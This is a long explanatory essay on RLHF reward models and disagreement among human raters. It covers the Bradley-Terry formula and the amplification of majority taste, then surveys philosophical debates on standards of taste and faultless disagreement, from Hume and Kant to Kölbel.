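# Differences of taste and human preference data: can one reward model serve raters who disagree?

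## How a reward model learns from people's choices

A reward model scores the outputs of another AI system. It takes a request and an answer, story or picture made in response, and returns one number, which is higher for outputs that people are more likely to prefer. To build the model, developers use human choices between two outputs for the same request. They fit the model to thousands or millions of these choices, then train a language model or an image generator to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies have relied on it since about 2022 to turn raw language models into assistants.

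A rater is anyone who chooses between outputs, including people called annotators, labellers or voters. A preference label records that a rater chose one output over another for the same prompt, or request. Most reward models rest on the assumption that all raters share one scale of quality. But raters do disagree, and about some things they may keep disagreeing however carefully they look.

### From a choice to a trained model

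The modern method began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good one. Instead, they showed raters pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of these comparisons was enough. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training sequence that became standard, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

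To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 preference labels, one for each pair. To build the reward model, the team took a language model, replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a single number, and trained the result on the labels. In the last step, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept it close to the version that had imitated the contractors, because training without one tends to produce odd outputs that the reward model overrates. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter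 InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Developers now train image generators in the same way on a larger scale. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a 27-billion-parameter reward model to about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of two models without knowing which is which. When they trained an image generator on that score alone, the score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. They therefore added automatic checks, such as whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, and with these checks one generator gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how developers can also use such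 scores to steer or select images during generation, without further training.

### From choices to scores

How do picks between pairs turn into numbers for single outputs? The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B, both for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that a rater chooses A at

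P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two items with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea. He gives each item a positive strength and sets A's chance of beating B to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. He then writes each strength as the exponential of a score.

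Fitting then means finding scores that make the actual labels as probable as possible. For each label the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. A label that the current scores make likely costs little, and one they make very unlikely costs a lot. For all the machinery around it, this is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

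Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the formula's probability of choosing A matches the observed share, P = 0.73. The gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B), is then log(73/27), or about 1.0. With no gap, the average loss would be 0.69. With a gap of 3 it would be 0.86, worse than with no gap, because the formula would make the 27 choices of B very improbable.

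The labels constrain only the difference between two outputs' scores, so scores of 1 for A and 0 for B fit them exactly as well as 101 and 100. Because raters only compare outputs for the same prompt, the zero point can also differ between prompts without changing any predicted choice. A limerick that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a letter to the tax office that scores 2. Developers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the example answers their contractors had written averaged 0.

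The example assumes a hundred raters for convenience. In the Arena votes that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines, among pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, more than 99.9% of the combinations of a prompt and a model pair had exactly one vote. With data like that, any estimate of 73% has to come from other raters' choices on similar prompts. Using their choices this way makes sense if the raters are interchangeable.

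### One scale for all raters

The score r depends on the prompt and the output, but not on who is judging. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give each rater i a private utility u_i(x, y) for output y given prompt x, and note that the standard procedure fits a single r(x, y) to all raters' pooled choices. This procedure assumes that every label comes from the same preference mechanism, whoever gave it, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

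Under the formula, the 27 raters who chose B share the same scale as the other 73. A ranks higher on that scale, and they chose B by chance. The formula can't represent them any other way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers entirely at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference is obvious. That assumption seems reasonable for judging backflips.

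Some later models give each rater a reliability k, which multiplies the score difference in the formula. A high k means the rater's choices closely follow the common scale, and a k near zero means they look random. Because all raters still share one scale, a careful rater whose taste agrees with the majority's on half the pairs and opposes it on the other half will get a k near zero, as will someone who clicks without reading. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the language model straight from the labels without a separate reward model, also keeps the single scale and the Bradley-Terry formula, as Liu and colleagues note.

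### A sum and a poem

Suppose 100 raters compare two outputs for each of two requests. For "What is 17 times 24?", the outputs are 408 and 398. For "Write a short poem about autumn", they are a neat rhyming poem and a spare unrhymed one. If 60 raters choose the first output in each case, the formula gives the same gap for both requests, log(60/40), or about 0.4.

The answer to the multiplication question is 408, and the 40 raters who chose 398 were hurrying, misread the question, or multiplied wrongly. If they worked it out again on paper, nearly all would switch. Their votes are mostly noise, which is variation in a rater's answers that does not repeat when the rater sees the same question again. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the similar example of counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document. A dissenting label there is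 probably a mistake, and the sensible response is to clean up the task.

No calculation would show that the 40 raters who chose the unrhymed poem were wrong. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish, asks which is better, and remarks that developers use preferences when no right answer exists. That is a strong claim, since people have long disputed whether one poem can be better than another in a way everyone should accept. Still, many of the 40 plausibly just like unrhymed verse and would choose it again next week, after a second reading and with every allusion explained. If so, the disagreement is stable, meaning that it remains when the same raters judge the same items again with care and full information. Kraus and Kroll want developers to keep and study disagreement that comes from raters' own experiences and beliefs, even though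 it will always be mixed with some noise.

But the 40 may have no such settled taste. The same 60/40 split would appear if all 100 raters leaned slightly towards rhyme and each picked it six times in ten. One round of votes can't distinguish these cases, but a second round on the same choice can. If the raters have firm tastes, they will all repeat their first choice. If each has a 60% chance of picking rhyme every time, only about 52% will (0.6² + 0.4²).

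Raters are rarely asked to judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one case, in which ten raters judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, and the raters were not judging poems. Still, if raters fail to repeat their own choices about a third of the time, it would be rash to assume that every disagreement between raters reflects a difference of taste.

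Agreement between raters, which developers report far more often, does not show how much of their disagreement would repeat if they judged the same outputs again. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, the rate expected if every pair of outputs split them about 84 to 16. Ziegler and colleagues, choosing the best of four texts, agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, although they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent. Developers usually treat dissent as noise anyway, often by taking a majority vote before training, even though *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters diverged on over 30% of examples in two datasets.

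### Three questions in one

Whether one reward model can serve raters who disagree depends on whether developers can fit one score to the raters' choices, what that score estimates, and whether that quantity is worth optimising.

Fitting a reward model will produce scores for almost any set of labels, but those scores may reproduce the raters' choices poorly, to a degree that depends on how the raters differ.

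It is harder to say what the scores estimate. For the sum, they are a noisy estimate of something every rater would accept after checking. For the poem, the gap of 0.4 may reflect only the share of rhyme-lovers among the people who happened to vote, and a new sample from a university poetry society might reverse its sign. Liu and colleagues regard choosing what to estimate as the central challenge for statisticians. The target could be an average utility, a subgroup's, an individual's, or some robust combination. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training data 72.4% of the time and those of held-out raters 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all of these raters had passed the same screening test, so the result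 is weak evidence about anyone else.

Training a language model against the reward model can widen a 60/40 split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the known solution for a language model trained to the optimum under the usual penalty. Its odds of producing A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/w), where w is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to write either autumn poem, then with w = 1 the trained model writes the rhyming one 60% of the time, matching the raters' votes. With w = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and with no penalty it never writes the unrhymed one. This is desirable for the sum, where the model should always answer 408, but for the poem it means that 40 raters in 100 would almost never see the one they chose.

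Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a lasting disagreement about beauty means that somebody is mistaken. Their answers bear on whether those 40 labels are errors about which poem is better or accurate reports of a different taste. A score that overrides the labels may be correct if they are errors, but otherwise it only reflects the taste of the majority.

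## Philosophical arguments that taste has a standard

According to an old proverb, there is no disputing about tastes. If that is right, neither the 40 raters who chose the unrhymed poem nor the 60 who chose the rhyming one made a mistake. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), treated the proverb as half right and began by making a good case for it.

An opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside itself, so when a thousand people hold different opinions, only one can be true. A feeling does not, so when a poem pleases one reader and bores another, both feelings are real and neither is wrong about the poem, because feelings do not describe it. Looking for real beauty is then as pointless as looking for the real taste of a food that is sweet to one person and bitter to another.

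Hume agrees that beauty lies in people's feelings and not in objects. But he notices that nobody applies the proverb consistently. If someone ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton, most readers would think it as absurd as ranking a molehill level with the mountain on Tenerife. Some people do prefer Ogilby, Hume admits, and everyone ignores them. The equality of tastes seems plausible only when two works are close in merit. (His other example has aged badly. He found it just as absurd to put John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison, and many readers now would put Bunyan ahead.)

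### Hume's critics

Hume argues that one feeling can be better than another even if neither describes anything. He reasons that human minds are built alike, so certain qualities tend to please and others to displease. A man with a fever is a poor judge of flavours, and a reader can likewise be in a better or worse condition to respond to a poem.

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste, the ability to notice every ingredient, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a large cask. Both called it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume says their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, though they would have had a harder time convincing anyone.

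A good critic needs four more things. The first is practice, because a first reading is hurried and confused, and Hume thinks nobody should judge an important work after going through it only once. The second is comparison, since a person who has seen only crude paintings will admire them. The third is freedom from prejudice, which means forgetting any friendship with the author and adopting the point of view of the intended audience. The fourth is enough good sense to follow how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Few people have all five qualities, and Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do.

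### Blameless differences

But Hume thinks good judges can still disagree because of their temperaments or the customs of their time and country. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some readers like plain writing and others like ornament. French and English audiences don't enjoy a Roman comedy whose heroine never comes on stage. When such a difference is "entirely blameless on both sides", Hume says, no standard can settle it.

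This account describes stable disagreement, because it assumes that both sides have already done everything a good critic should. Hume, though known for defending a standard of taste, holds that there is no standard for some matters of taste.

Hume limits the exception. A critic may prefer comedy but is mistaken if he condemns every other kind of writing, so what a person likes best can differ from what he should judge to be good. Hume also refuses to extend the exception to morals. He doesn't object to ancient poems in which princesses fetch their own water. But when a poet describes vicious conduct without disapproval, Hume counts this as a real defect in the poem, even if such conduct was normal at the time. This limit is less secure than the rest because he bases it on his own moral confidence, and a reader equally confident of different morals would draw it elsewhere.

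The choice between the two autumn poems looks much like Hume's example of ornament and plainness. If the poems are about equally good and the raters read them with care, neither group is wrong. If the unrhymed poem is clumsy and the 40 have read too little verse to notice, Hume would say they are wrong.

### Kant on wine and beauty

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that a judgment of taste rests on a feeling of pleasure and does not describe the object itself. He was puzzled that people who make such judgments still expect everyone to agree.

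People don't expect others to agree about everything they enjoy. In Kant's example, a man who says that Canary wine is pleasant will happily accept the correction that it is pleasant to him. Kant calls such pleasures agreeable, and he includes a liking for the colour violet, or for wind instruments over strings. He accepts that everyone has their own taste in these things. But Kant thinks it would be laughable to defend a poem or a building by saying that it is "beautiful for me", because anyone who calls a thing beautiful claims to judge for everybody. He demands that others agree, whether or not he expects them to.

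Kant distinguishes the two pleasures by whether they involve interest, by which he means any stake in the thing's existence. If asked whether a palace is beautiful, he writes, he might reply that he disapproves of the vanity of the great, or that on a desert island he wouldn't bother to wish for a palace if he had a comfortable hut. Neither reply answers the question, which is whether the mere sight of the palace pleases him. When a person's pleasure doesn't depend on any want or purpose of his own, he can find no private reason for it, so he supposes that others should feel it too.

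Kant also has a theory of this pleasure. Perceiving anything takes imagination, which gathers what we sense, and understanding, which applies a concept to it. When we perceive a beautiful object, the two powers work in harmony without settling on a definite concept, and we enjoy this "free play". Everyone needs both powers to know anything, so everyone should be capable of the pleasure.

*Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste* presents a well-known difficulty for the theory as a dilemma. If having these mental powers is enough to produce the pleasure, every object a person perceives should please him. If it isn't enough, the fact that everyone has the powers doesn't show that everyone should feel the pleasure. Rind argues that the appeal to interest also fails to separate the beautiful from the agreeable, although he thinks Kant's argument is stronger when restated without it. In the Stanford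 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), Nick Zangwill finds the free-play theory implausible and advises keeping Kant's problem but not his solution. That seems right, because Kant describes very well what people claim when they call something beautiful but is much less convincing on why they are entitled to claim it.

### Why Kant thinks no proof can settle it

Kant denies that votes can make a judgment of taste valid. If a hundred people praise a poem that leaves a reader cold, he may wonder whether he has read enough poetry, but their praise can't make him find it beautiful. Rules can't make a judgment of taste valid either. If someone reads Kant a bad poem and cites famous critics to show that it obeys every rule, he will refuse to listen and conclude that the rules are wrong or don't apply. Similarly, a guest who hears that a dish contains ingredients he likes still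 has to taste it to judge it.

Kant gives the example of a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful, whatever the public and his friends think. He may change it to win recognition, but he will still think they are wrong. He gives up his opinion of his own accord only years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment.

Kant holds that people can reasonably argue about beauty even though they can't prove their judgments. He distinguishes disputing, in which people expect to reach agreement by proof from definite concepts, from quarreling, in which they hope to agree without proof. Only quarreling is possible about beauty, and the hope of agreement makes sense only if judgments of taste have some ground beyond private feeling. This leaves Kant with a contradiction to resolve, because a judgment of taste would be provable if it rested on concepts, but would have no claim to other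 people's agreement if it didn't. He answers that it rests on an indeterminate concept, that of a reality underlying both the object and the person judging it, from which nobody can derive anything about particular objects. Kant concedes that he can't make this any clearer.

### Realism and the argument from practice

Before the eighteenth century, the usual view was that beauty is a property of objects. Medieval philosophers mostly held this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste*. Aquinas, for example, named proportion, wholeness and radiance as the conditions of beauty. Modern aesthetic realists defend a later version, which Simoniti defines as the claim that things in the external world have aesthetic properties, and that statements about these properties are not just reports of an observer's experiences. On this view, Knut, a polar bear, is cute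 in the same full sense that he is heavy and hairy, and people who coo over him are responding to a property he has.

Simoniti notes that most philosophers have not treated realism about beauty as a serious option. Evers thinks that many of them should instead take one version of it as their default view, because their other commitments already favour it. In this version, truths about beauty hold because of a distinct kind of fact that is neither physical nor psychological.

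The main support for realism comes from the way people talk and behave. Zangwill argues that anyone who judges a thing beautiful takes some such judgments to be correct and others incorrect, and that a person who doesn't is doing something else, such as saying what they like. People who deny in theory that these judgments can be correct still treat some music as better than other music. Zangwill also thinks realism is more tolerant than scepticism, though sceptics often think the opposite, because only people who believe in right and wrong answers can admit that their own might be wrong. Surveys in which most people deny that taste can be correct don't persuade him, because people often describe their own thinking badly.

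In *De Gustibus* (2015), Peter Kivy similarly appealed to the fact that people argue about art. He held that they do so for the same reason they argue about facts, which is to persuade others that their belief is true. Campuzano Gomez objects that this neglects how hard it is to change what a person appreciates. For example, a reader can accept every point in a review and still not enjoy the novel.

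The argument from practice shows at most that people assume a standard of correctness. They might be wrong to assume it, and Zangwill leaves open whether the whole practice is defective. A standard of correctness also doesn't require realism. Hume found one in human nature, and Zangwill himself grants that talk of aesthetic truth need not commit anyone to a separate aesthetic reality. Jonker goes further and defends Roger Scruton's argument that aesthetic words don't refer to aesthetic properties at all. Other philosophers, including Max Kölbel, accept that people really contradict one another about taste but deny that either side must be mistaken.

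### Do good critics and good art define each other?

The traditional objection to Hume is that he argues in a circle. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes Kivy's 1967 version of the objection, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are people with Hume's five qualities, and people with those qualities are the ones who approve good works.

An observer can check most of the five qualities without deciding which art is good. For example, they can find out whether a critic reasons well, holds a grudge against the author, or has read a wide range of poems. Delicacy is harder to check because it means responding to the features that make a work beautiful or ugly, so the observer would have to know which features those are.

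Windsor's solution is the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later, and people can establish this without first finding a good critic. From works that last, they can draw general rules about what pleases and use them to test a critic, as the key tested Sancho's kinsmen. To convince a doubter, a critic states a rule and gives an example in which he feels its effect himself. She then points to the same feature, in a fainter form, in the work they disagree about. If he had missed it, he has some reason to think that she sees more than he does.

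Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's outstretched hand is too large for its distance from the viewer, which the other had not noticed. If this happens in room after room, the second visitor has good reason to admit that the first has more delicate taste. Such evidence is never conclusive, since the same disproportion would not be a fault in a cubist picture.

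This breaks the circle, but Hume's case now depends heavily on the test of time, and Caravaggio is an awkward example of it. He fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and did not recover until the early twentieth. Hume never says how many centuries or countries a work must please. Zangwill's deeper objection is that nobody could know that these five qualities make a better critic without already understanding what makes an aesthetic judgment better. Hume's reply is that everyone values these qualities. Windsor doubts that everyone does, noting that some dance music may be best appreciated drunk and that the American critic Clement Greenberg refused to practise with a painting before judging it.

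Windsor therefore suggests giving up the single universal standard. People would belong to several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and good critics, and a baroque painting would be good or bad by the standard of its world. This is a sensible repair, but Hume wanted a standard that could reconcile people who disagree. Many people who disagree about art belong to different worlds, so they would have no shared standard to settle their disagreement.

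### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

In 2002 the American philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what good critics like, even if such critics can be found. If a man enjoys sentimental pictures of cottages, learning that experts enjoy Caravaggio doesn't obviously give him a reason to change.

Levinson answers that the man with the cottages can learn from the news where to find something better. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) summarises his view that a work's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, who can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. They have access to rewards that he is missing, and they can guide him to them. Hume had already observed that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

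This argument is persuasive as advice to someone who could develop his taste and wants to. It is weaker for a person who has tried Caravaggio and been bored, or who has other uses for his time. And even if it gives someone a reason to learn, it doesn't follow that anyone should now hand him the picture a critic would choose.

Levinson later worried that if everyone reached his ideal of perfected taste, they would all prefer the same works, and each would lose what he calls an aesthetic personality. His main reply is that ideal critics can still prefer different works among those they agree are equally good. Riggle is unconvinced because Levinson doesn't explain why preferences that play no part in deciding a work's value should count as part of someone's aesthetic personality. If they did play a part, the critics would presumably share them. Still, Levinson is one of the strongest modern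 defenders of ideal critics, and he has ended up close to Hume's blameless differences, with disagreement confined to works of equal merit.

### Whose taste?

Hume's description of good critics seems to fit his own friends, so his standard may simply reflect the taste of his social circle. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu developed this suspicion into a theory in *Distinction* (1979), which drew on surveys of more than a thousand French people in the 1960s. Their preferences in music, painting and much else followed their education and class background. Bourdieu argued that cultivated taste serves to set people apart from those in lower classes, and that people who have it mistake the effects of their upbringing for a natural gift.

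Passages in Hume and Kant support Bourdieu's criticism that their accounts of taste reflect class. Hume remarks that a crude painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration. Kant holds that we can tell which people have taste only when they have all they want, and Bourdieu reads disinterested pleasure as a luxury that Kant presents as a universal capacity. Feminist philosophers have made a similar criticism about sex. Carolyn Korsmeyer, in an essay on gendered concepts in Hume, argued that the human nature he appeals to is covertly male. Hume illustrates how taste changes with age by describing a man's reading at twenty, forty and fifty. The test of time offers little protection against these biases, because for most of history the people who decided which works to print, teach and perform came from a small class and were nearly all men.

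Hume has a fair reply. A critic who dismisses a novel because a woman wrote it is prejudiced, and by Hume's own standard his verdict loses its authority. Taste follows education, but so does skill in mathematics, so this doesn't show that taste is only a social marker. And critics of the canon often claim that it left out works better than those it kept, which assumes that some works are better than others.

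These replies defend the idea that taste has a standard, but they give much less reason to think anyone has found it. If Kant is right, an outsider can't force critics to accept her judgment of an artwork the way a self-taught mathematician can force professors to accept a proof. A prejudice that every qualified critic shares could then last for centuries without any of them noticing. Windsor defends Hume against the charge of circularity, but also thinks that Hume's reliance on a narrow range of Western classics undermines his claims about universal beauty.

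### Which disagreements should shrink

If the hundred raters read a great deal of poetry and then compared the two autumn poems again, Hume would expect less of the disagreement that came from haste, inexperience or prejudice. Disagreement should shrink most where the works are far apart in merit, so that practised readers nearly all put Milton above Ogilby. Between poems of similar merit, it should stop falling well above zero, and what remains should depend on age, temperament and country. If Hume's remark about Ovid and Tacitus is right, a person's favourites should also stay the same from week to week but change gradually over decades.

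Kant gives no reason to expect judgments of the agreeable to change. He says judgments of beauty demand agreement, but he does not predict it. He does imply that a reader who learns how the other 99 voted may change his answer, as the young poet altered his verses, without coming to find the other poem more beautiful. Only rereading the poems with sharper judgment could do that.

A realist should expect people to agree more as they perceive more, just as they do about other facts. But some facts can remain undiscovered, and Zangwill allows that comparisons between very different works may have no right answer. Lasting disagreement among experts is therefore only weak evidence against realism, which makes realism hard to test.

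Hume and Bourdieu would both expect trained readers to agree more than untrained ones, but Bourdieu would say this is because trained readers have learned to like what their teachers like. Agreement among experts is consistent with both explanations. A better test would be to have readers from two literary traditions with little contact read widely in each other's tradition, with no teacher telling them what to admire. Hume would expect the two groups' verdicts to move closer together, apart from some differences of custom. If Bourdieu is right, reading alone should leave most of the gap, which should close only when the groups share the same schooling and the same reasons to want to seem cultivated.

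## Philosophical arguments that both sides can be right

Hume called some lasting differences of taste blameless. But a person can be blameless and still be wrong. A traveller who trusts a slow station clock, for example, is wrong about the time but not to blame. Can two people contradict each other about beauty without either being wrong?

*Faultless Disagreement*, a paper Kölbel presented in 2003, defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person judges that p, another judges that not-p, and neither has made a mistake. In his main example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both know the painters' work and have thought about it enough. Kölbel expects most people to agree that each woman may hold the view she ought to hold, and that either would then be making a mistake if she changed her mind. He doesn't consider every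 dispute about taste faultless. If Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he has made an ordinary mistake that a photograph could correct.

### A short proof that it is impossible

Kölbel then gives a proof, from two assumptions, that no such case can exist. The first is the equivalence schema for truth: it is true that p if and only if p. The second is that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true. Let p be the claim that Matisse is better than Picasso.

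1. Olivia believes p, and Felicity believes not-p.
2. Suppose that p. Then, by the equivalence schema, not-p is not true. Felicity believes it, so she has made a mistake.
3. Suppose instead that not-p. Then p is not true. Olivia believes it, so she has made a mistake.
4. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The proof doesn't depend on the subject being painting, so if it works, no disagreement is faultless. People who accept it have to explain why Olivia and Felicity seem faultless. They can say that one of them is at fault, or that the two don't really disagree. People who reject the proof have to give up one of its assumptions.

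Changing the logic helps only partly. Step 4 relies on the assumption that either p or not-p must hold, which intuitionist logicians refuse to make. The British philosopher Crispin Wright took the intuitionist approach in 2001, which lets him decline to say that one of the women is wrong. But he can't say that neither is wrong, because intuitionists accept a variant of the proof that rules this out.

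### Someone is wrong

Realists accept the proof and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. This fits what the two women say, since one asserts what the other denies. But people don't treat all disagreements alike. If two people count the guests in a room and get different totals, they assume that somebody miscounted. If they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume that anyone is mistaken, and they see nothing to investigate. Kölbel thinks a theory should explain this difference, and a plain realist has no explanation.

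In *Talking with Vultures*, Ferrari and Wright (2017) discuss an example from Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne in which a talking vulture insists that rotting flesh is fabulous. Replying that the vulture is wrong would seem chauvinistic, but Ferrari and Wright see a more serious problem. A realist about taste must explain what fact the vulture has missed and why humans are better placed to detect it.

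A milder realist, such as Wright in 1992, allows that both parties may have reasoned perfectly. One of them believes something false, but the disagreement is faultless in the sense that she did nothing she should have avoided. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone could have all the relevant evidence, reason without error, and still arrive at a falsehood.

If the realist answers that she lacked some piece of evidence, her case looks like any honest mistake. In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) imagines Dave, who believes that milk costs 50p a pint in the local shop because someone reliable told him so, when it actually costs 60p. Dave's belief is justified but false, and his dispute with someone who knows the price is not what people mean when they say there is no disputing about taste. Together, Kölbel's question and Baker's example leave the milder realist with very few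 replies.

### Each speaks for herself

Contextualists hold that Olivia and Felicity are making claims about different things. In the simplest version, when Olivia says that Matisse is better, she means that she prefers him, or that her own standard of taste ranks him higher. In other versions, the standard belongs to her group, or to the experts her society recognises. "Better" works rather like "nearby", which picks out a different area depending on where the speaker is. On this view, both women can be telling the truth, which explains why neither is at fault.

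If both sides in a dispute about taste can be right, it is harder to see why they count as disagreeing. MacFarlane (2007), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls this the problem of lost disagreement. If one person says only that apples taste good to him, and another says only that they don't taste good to her, each can accept everything the other has said.

Kölbel adds an argument about changing one's mind. Suppose he believes on Monday that Matisse is better, and also that he prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he looks at more paintings and changes his mind about which is better. He would now say that Monday's verdict was false, although he was right about what he preferred at the time. The simplest kind of contextualist can't allow this, because on that theory the verdict and the report of his preference were the same claim.

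Ferrari and Wright test whether "delicious" shifts with the questioner's taste as "nearby" shifts with location. A regular customer and a newcomer are sitting in a Japanese restaurant. The newcomer asks whether the sushi is delicious, and the waiter, guessing that he won't like it, says no. When the regular protests, the waiter tells him that it is delicious and explains that he was answering the newcomer. If "delicious" did shift in this way, the waiter's explanation would be perfectly good, but it sounds absurd to most people.

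Contextualists have a good reply to the charge of lost disagreement, which is that people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, where one person is for something and another is against it. People seem to use the word "disagree" for both. If someone says "I like this chilli", a friend can answer "I disagree, it's too hot", though neither doubts that the first speaker likes it. Wyatt goes further in *How to Canberra-plan disagreement*, arguing that disagreement about food consists of clashing preferences, not beliefs.

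But different preferences don't always clash. Two diners don't conflict if one wants the last piece of cake and the other is full, but they do if both want it, even though their desires are then alike. Marques and García-Carpintero (2014), in *Disagreement about Taste*, therefore look for desires that can't both be satisfied. They imagine one critic who thinks the restaurant Noma is better than Mugaritz and another who thinks the reverse. Each could eat at the place he likes. They suggest the critics conflict because one wants *us* to favour Noma and the other wants *us* to favour Mugaritz. People who have to act together benefit from liking the same things, so such desires could plausibly have evolved.

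This works well for critics who have to compile a joint ranking, or for a couple choosing wallpaper. It is less convincing for two strangers who never meet and don't care what anyone else likes, yet still seem to disagree. Marques and García-Carpintero also grant that most people, before they think about it, assume the critics' claims can't both be right, but they treat this as a mistake about how the words work. They may be right, but that is an awkward position for a theory meant to describe how people use those words.

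### Voicing an attitude

Expressivists think Olivia is voicing her preference, much as she might by applauding, and not reporting that preference or anything else. This explains why people who call a picture beautiful usually want to keep looking at it, and it doesn't require any special facts about beauty. If a verdict of taste can't be true or false, the assumptions about truth in Kölbel's proof don't seem to apply to it.

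Kölbel answers with a dilemma. A.J. Ayer, who held a blunt form of expressivism, concluded that people can't really dispute questions of value, so on his account Olivia and Felicity don't disagree. Simon Blackburn and other later expressivists allow that value judgments can be inconsistent with each other, as beliefs can. But they would surely also accept that, if sardines are not tasty, it is a mistake to judge that they are. Kölbel can use this principle, which doesn't mention truth, to repeat the whole proof.

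Ayer's side of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Kölbel's definition requires one person to judge that p and the other that not-p, so it excludes disagreement in attitude. An expressivist who follows Stevenson can say that Olivia and Felicity disagree in attitude. On Blackburn's side, an expressivist could add that calling Felicity "mistaken" only expresses another attitude towards her. This makes the proof's conclusion much less alarming, but it doesn't let anyone say that both women are right.

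### True by one taste, false by another

Kölbel's solution is to revise the assumption that believing something untrue is a mistake. He thinks people learn as they learn the language that they needn't agree about everything. A teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will let a child believe that it is delicious. She will object only if the child calls it delicious without wanting to eat it, because then he hasn't understood the word. Calling food tasty is tied to wanting it, and people's constitutions differ, so Kölbel thinks it would be crazy to insist that they all agree about what is tasty.

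He therefore makes truth relative to what he calls a perspective. Olivia and Felicity are judging the same proposition, which is true in Olivia's perspective and false in Felicity's, much as "it is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Under his revised rule, a belief is a mistake if it is untrue in the believer's *own* perspective. Neither woman breaks this rule, so the proof fails. When people count the chairs in a room, the answer is the same in all their perspectives, so anyone who reaches a different one is wrong. People also can't choose their perspective at will, so someone who finds anchovies revolting can't have one in which anchovies are tasty.

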